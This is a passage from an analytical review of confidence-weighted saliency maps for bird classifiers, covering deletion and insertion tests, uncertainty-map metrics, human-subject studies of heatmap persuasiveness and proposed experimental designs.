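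*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph, so the images in its early steps stay close to natural ones. Englebert and colleagues use blur to reduce the problem of unnatural images but acknowledge that blur does not solve it. They still consider looking at the maps the best way to compare methods, which relies on the human judgement that Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to avoid.

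A test can also avoid this circularity by controlling which parts of the image the network can use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) describes a network similar to VGG that cannot use the lower part of the image, so any positive attribution there must be wrong, regardless of how masking changes the confidence. Most methods in the Grad-CAM family can produce such attributions. Multiplying by a confidence map would correct them only if that map were near zero in the unused area.

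### Are sharper maps more faithful?

Wang and Vasconcelos present sharpness as an advantage of the product map, but a sharper map can leave out evidence that the classifier uses. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, found a clear case. They trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and compared two kinds of map on 200 test images. The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and stayed on the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond:

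| Method | Average drop | Increase in confidence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 97.4% | 0.5% | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 53.7% | 7.5% | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Random order | not reported | not reported | 0.211 | 0.605 |

The sharper map was less faithful on all four measures. Ahmed and Syfullah argue that this happened because the network combines evidence from the whole hand, so showing only the fingers removes context it needs. Both methods did much better than a random order of pixels, so the sharper map did find relevant places, but not enough of them.

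This does not mean Grad-CAM is generally more faithful than Grad-CAM++. In the original comparison by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ had the lower average drop on ImageNet, at 36.8% against 46.6%. Its maps were also larger in that setting, because it was designed to cover whole objects and several objects at once. Poppi and colleagues measured the difference in map size on VGG-16, where the total brightness was 26% of the maximum for Grad-CAM++ and 16% for Grad-CAM. In both studies, the broader map had the lower average drop.

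This pattern is partly built into the measure, since a broader map hides less of the image. Opti-CAM's near-zero drop also fits, because Zhang and colleagues describe its maps as more spread out. Deletion and insertion are less affected, but their scores still depend on how spread out a map is. *Making Sense of Dependence* reports that sharper maps improve deletion and broader ones improve insertion, because broad maps add useful secondary information early. Zhang and colleagues, however, hold that both measures give better scores to small, compact maps.

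A product map's values are never higher than the class map's, so its average drop will tend to be higher, and therefore worse, even if it ranks the pixels equally well. A fair comparison would have to give both maps the same visible area. If the product map still had a higher drop, it would probably have removed evidence that the classifier uses, most likely the cardinal's red body.

### Testing the confidence map itself

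Masking tests of the product map would not show whether its second factor is a good explanation of confidence. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test maps like this second factor on their own. It studies maps of uncertainty, computed by running a network many times with random units or connections switched off. Each run gives an attribution map, and a feature's contribution to the uncertainty is the variance of its attribution across runs.

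Their framework has eight metrics for five properties:

| Property | What a good uncertainty map does | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | uncertainty falls when the highest-ranked features disappear | 1 |
| Consistency | repeating the calculation gives a similar map | 2 |
| Continuity | similar inputs give similar maps | 1 |
| Compactness | the attribution is concentrated on few features | 1 |
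| Conveyance | added uncertainty appears in the map where it should | 3 |

Conveyance is their own addition. One of its three metrics disturbs a single feature and measures how far that feature rises in the ranking of contributions to uncertainty. A feature that moves from tenth place to second scores (10 − 2)/10, or 0.8. The other two metrics compare the map with a mathematical approximation of how the uncertainty should spread through the network.

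The results depended heavily on the data. On a table of 11 measurements of wines, the rank metric was about 0.7 for three attribution functions, including integrated gradients. On images of handwritten digits, it was negative for every method, meaning that patches with inverted colours moved down the ranking instead of up. Schiller and colleagues could not tell whether the maps or the metric caused the negative values. The rank metric also barely correlated with the other conveyance metrics.

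Their deletion test for correctness was similarly unstable. The ranking of methods was fairly consistent from one wine to the next (average correlation 0.85) but not from one digit to the next (0.26). Removing a feature can also add new uncertainty by making the input too unusual. They conclude that no single metric is enough to judge a map of uncertainty. They tested only small networks and maps based on variance, so their results are weak evidence about GALORE's confidence maps, but the same kinds of test could apply to them. For example, blurring a cardinal's head should lower the confidence map there if the head is the source of the classifier's confidence.

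### A test for the product map

A useful test would compare the product map with the plain map on a classifier for similar birds, using all three of GALORE's confidence scores. It would hide or reveal the same share of pixels for every map, and repeat this with at least two kinds of fill, such as blur and a flat colour. It would also report results separately for photographs with a close rival class, because a comparison with rivals matters most there.

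The controls are just as important. Testing the square of the class map would show how much of any change in average drop comes from contrast alone. Testing the confidence map by itself would show whether the multiplication is necessary. Tests of the easiness score should include the control missing from GALORE, the product of class maps from two separately trained classifiers. A random pixel order would provide a lower bound.

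To avoid favouring one kind of map, the test should track the logit of the predicted class, its probability, and the difference between the top two logits. Hiding the cardinal's body should lower the cardinal logit but hardly change the difference between it and the tanager logit, while hiding the head should reduce that difference. If the product map did better than the plain map on the difference but worse on the logit, it would be more class-specific but would leave out evidence the two classes share. If it did better only on the probability, the reason could simply be that the plain map explains the logit rather than the probability.

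## Studies with people

Wang and Vasconcelos ran two studies with people, and both gave good results for their framework. But the studies tested deliberative and counterfactual explanations rather than the product map, and neither compared maps with and without the confidence factor.

### Naming the classes a region could belong to

The first study tested whether people see the same ambiguities as the classifier. Wang and Vasconcelos took regions from deliberative maps, which mark places that support two classes and make the image hard to classify. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw one region next to example photographs of five classes. Two of the five were the classes that the algorithm had paired for that region, such as the Laysan Albatross and the Glaucous-winged Gull. The workers picked the two classes the region most likely belonged to,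 or chose "Don't know", as they did about 12% of the time. They also did this task with random crops of the same size.

| Agreement on the two classes | Algorithm's regions | Random crops |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the algorithm | 51.9% | 26.3% |
| Workers with one another | 59.4% | 33.7% |

Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that the algorithm's regions are much better than random crops at predicting the ambiguities people see. They don't state how many workers took part or how many regions the workers judged, so the margin of error is unknown.

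Five classes form ten possible pairs, so blind guessing would match the algorithm at most 10% of the time. People shown random crops matched it more often, perhaps because the algorithm picks its pairs from the five most probable classes, which usually resemble the bird in the photograph. Both kinds of agreement were higher with the algorithm's regions than with random crops, by almost the same amount (25.6 and 25.7 percentage points). One simple explanation is that the algorithm's regions contain more recognisable parts of the bird, while a random crop may be mostly sky. In that case, regions from any map that located the bird would have beaten the random crops. The study can't show whether the confidence factor helped, because all the algorithm's regions came from maps that included it.

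### Teaching people to tell two birds apart

The second study, which first appeared in SCOUT, used counterfactual explanations to teach people. Wang and Vasconcelos adapted an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which learners classify birds and get feedback on their mistakes. The feedback shows a photograph of the correct class and one of the class the learner chose, and highlights the regions that distinguish them. Wang and Vasconcelos chose a harder pair of birds, the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler, which vary a lot within each class and can't be told apart by colour alone.

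The learners first took a test of 20 photographs, and all of them chose "Don't know". They then trained on 10 pairs of birds. Everything outside the highlighted regions was dark, and Wang and Vasconcelos told the learners not to be distracted by the dark areas. The final test had 20 photographs, with two possible answers and no highlighting. Mean accuracy was 95% after training with the counterfactual regions, 77% after training with whole images lit, and 60% after training with random regions, which the learners didn't know were random.

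Again, Wang and Vasconcelos don't state the number of participants. This hardly matters for the 95%, since someone guessing has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting at least 19 of 20 answers right. But a guesser gets at least 12 right, or 60%, about a quarter of the time. With only a few learners, the result for random regions could be luck, and the gap between 95% and 77% would be uncertain too.

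The 77% is the more informative comparison, because random regions hide most of what a learner needs to see. The 18-point gap suggests pointing to the right parts helps people learn. However, the regions came from discriminant maps, so the rival class's map may account for the whole gain. Testing this would have required a group that trained with regions computed without the confidence factor.

Good teaching material also doesn't have to explain the classifier. An expert could mark the same parts by hand from a field guide, and learners might do just as well even if the classifier relied on something else.

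### Would people prefer the sharper map?

No participant in either study saw a product map or rated how convincing a map was. Wang and Vasconcelos call the product map "more convincing" based on their own judgement and the tests with annotated parts. It is plausible that people would agree, but research on how they perceive heatmaps gives some reason for doubt.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed Grad-CAM maps to 90 people. For each map, they saw nine displays with different settings and selected the ones that captured the object well. They selected 3.6 of the nine on average when the map covered more than the object, and 2.4 when it covered too little. They also selected more displays when the brightness was concentrated in a few areas, especially when the map covered too much.

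These two preferences could conflict for a product map, which tends to be more concentrated than the class map but covers less of the bird. A map that highlights only the cardinal's head might look incomplete to many people. But Zhao and colleagues asked how well a map fit an object, and people who want to know why the bird is a cardinal and not a tanager might well prefer a map of just the head.

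An older comparison also favoured broad regions. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) reports a crowd test that gives higher scores to maps that reveal the important areas of a food photograph early. Grad-CAM scored 0.639, three methods with finer maps scored between 0.396 and 0.469, and a random order scored 0.334. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM did best because its coarse grid produces connected regions instead of scattered pixels. A product map computed on the same grid might keep this advantage, unless the confidence map breaks up the region.

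### Persuading and informing

Even if people did find product maps more convincing, the maps might only lead them to accept more predictions, whether correct or wrong. To be useful, a map should help people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

Suppose people who see plain maps accept 80% of a classifier's correct predictions and 40% of its wrong ones. With a more persuasive map, they accept 90% and 60%. If half the predictions in the test are wrong, the share of right decisions falls from 70% to 65%. But if a tenth are wrong, it rises from 78% to 85%, because accepting everything is a good strategy with an accurate classifier. A study that uses mostly correct predictions can therefore make a persuasive map look informative.

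In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. After the explanation, their mean confidence rose slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. The result concerns explanations in general, so it may not apply to heatmaps.

People's ratings could show that a product map is more convincing, but not that trusting it is wise. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of heatmap research, warns that the better of two methods can turn out worse when researchers measure performance instead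 of opinion.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which fifty people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Do heatmaps help people spot errors?

Evidence that heatmaps help people judge image classifiers is mixed. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which people saw an image, the classifier's prediction and a heatmap, then decided whether the prediction was correct. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), maps with better scores on automatic tests did not lead to better decisions. Participants often judged correctly even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, probably because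 they could recognise the object themselves.

This is less likely with two similar birds that most people don't know. Baer and colleagues also summarise a bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, in which deliberately wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Non-experts, who have the most to gain from explanations, may therefore be the least able to notice bad ones.

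To prevent participants from relying on what they already knew, Baer and colleagues replaced photographs with artificial curves. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random fluctuations of similar size. A heatmap marked the location, and 200 participants had to predict how a simulated AI would classify the curve. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they made 20 predictions without it. The four groups saw heatmaps that overlapped the true location to different degrees:

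| Overlap with the true location | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants who saw maps with 70% or 55% overlap predicted the AI little better than guessing, which would give 50% accuracy. The difference between the groups with 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only in the group with fully correct maps. All four groups saw heatmaps of the same smoothness and colour intensity, so participants couldn't tell from a map's appearance that it was misplaced.

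For product maps, a slightly better score on annotated parts might make no measurable difference to users, but a larger improvement could matter a great deal. A sharp map that highlights the wrong place would look just as good as one that highlights the right place.

Highlighting can help when people can check the evidence. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about documents and highlights where it found the answer. Participants reliably told correct answers from incorrect ones. When they saw only the highlighted evidence, they found the correct answer 88% of the time in four examples with good explanations and 15% of the time in two with bad ones. Their average confidence was 6.4 on a seven-point scale with the good explanations and 3.35 with the bad ones. Six examples are very few,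 and reading a highlighted line of text is easier than judging a highlighted bird's head. A user who can't tell a cardinal from a tanager would need reference photographs of both to check the map.

### A confidence number instead of a map

A developer could also show the plain map with the confidence score printed beside it. The product map may show where the confidence comes from, but because of min-max normalisation it doesn't show how high the confidence is. The score could well be more useful for deciding whether to trust a prediction.

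It is hard to predict how people will respond to a classifier's confidence score. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) studied AI lie detection and found that participants departed further from the AI's judgment when it was more confident. When a low-accuracy AI gave a verdict of "deceptive", their average deviation rose from 5.8 for indecisive verdicts to 39.5 for very confident ones. With a high-accuracy AI, it rose from 7.9 to 26.4. Part of the increase may be arithmetic, because an extreme verdict leaves more room to disagree. Still, participants clearly didn't just follow a confident AI. People may react differently to bird photographs than to accusations of lying, however.

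Medical studies often show a confidence score alongside the heatmap. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants diagnosed joint problems on X-rays and rated their own confidence. They then saw the AI's diagnosis, its confidence score and a Grad-CAM heatmap in one panel, and gave a final diagnosis. Recording judgements before and after is a good way to measure the AI's influence, but any change could come from the AI's diagnosis, the score or the heatmap. The design therefore can't show whether the score alone would do as well.

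### An experiment that would test the claim

To test whether confidence weighting makes maps more convincing or more useful, researchers could train a classifier on similar birds and show its predictions to several groups of people. All groups would see the same photographs, the predicted class and reference pictures of that class and its closest rival. One group would get nothing else, and the others would also see one of the following:

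- the confidence score as a number
- the plain class map
- the class map squared, to measure the effect of contrast alone
- the product map
- a map that has nothing to do with the classifier

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used similar controls, with one group that saw no explanation and another that saw a map of visually striking areas. In one of its scenarios, half of the examples were incorrect, so participants could not score well by accepting everything. In the bird experiment, the errors should mostly be confusions between close rivals, since a class-specific map ought to help there.

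Participants would first judge whether each prediction was correct and say how sure they were, then learn the true class and rate the map. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) followed this order with 200 participants, who saw heatmaps from one attribution method with or without an added processing step and had to work out which object each map was for. Comparing maps with and without the confidence factor in the same way would isolate that factor's effect. Asking the questions separately would distinguish how well a map informs people from how strongly it persuades them.

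A second task would directly test whether the maps are class-specific. Participants would see only the highlighted part of a bird and try to pick the class the classifier predicted from several similar ones. Every map should reveal the same share of the image, as in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), where participants chose from four classes or answered "Not sure".

Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group, with 20 test questions each, would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. At that group size, the six groups here would need about 300 people in total, and more if the expected effect is smaller.

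If participants rated the product map higher than both the plain and the squared map, that would support the claim that confidence weighting makes maps more convincing. To count as more useful, the product map would also have to help participants make more correct decisions without accepting more of the classifier's errors. If the group shown only the number did equally well, there would be little reason to compute a confidence map for this purpose.
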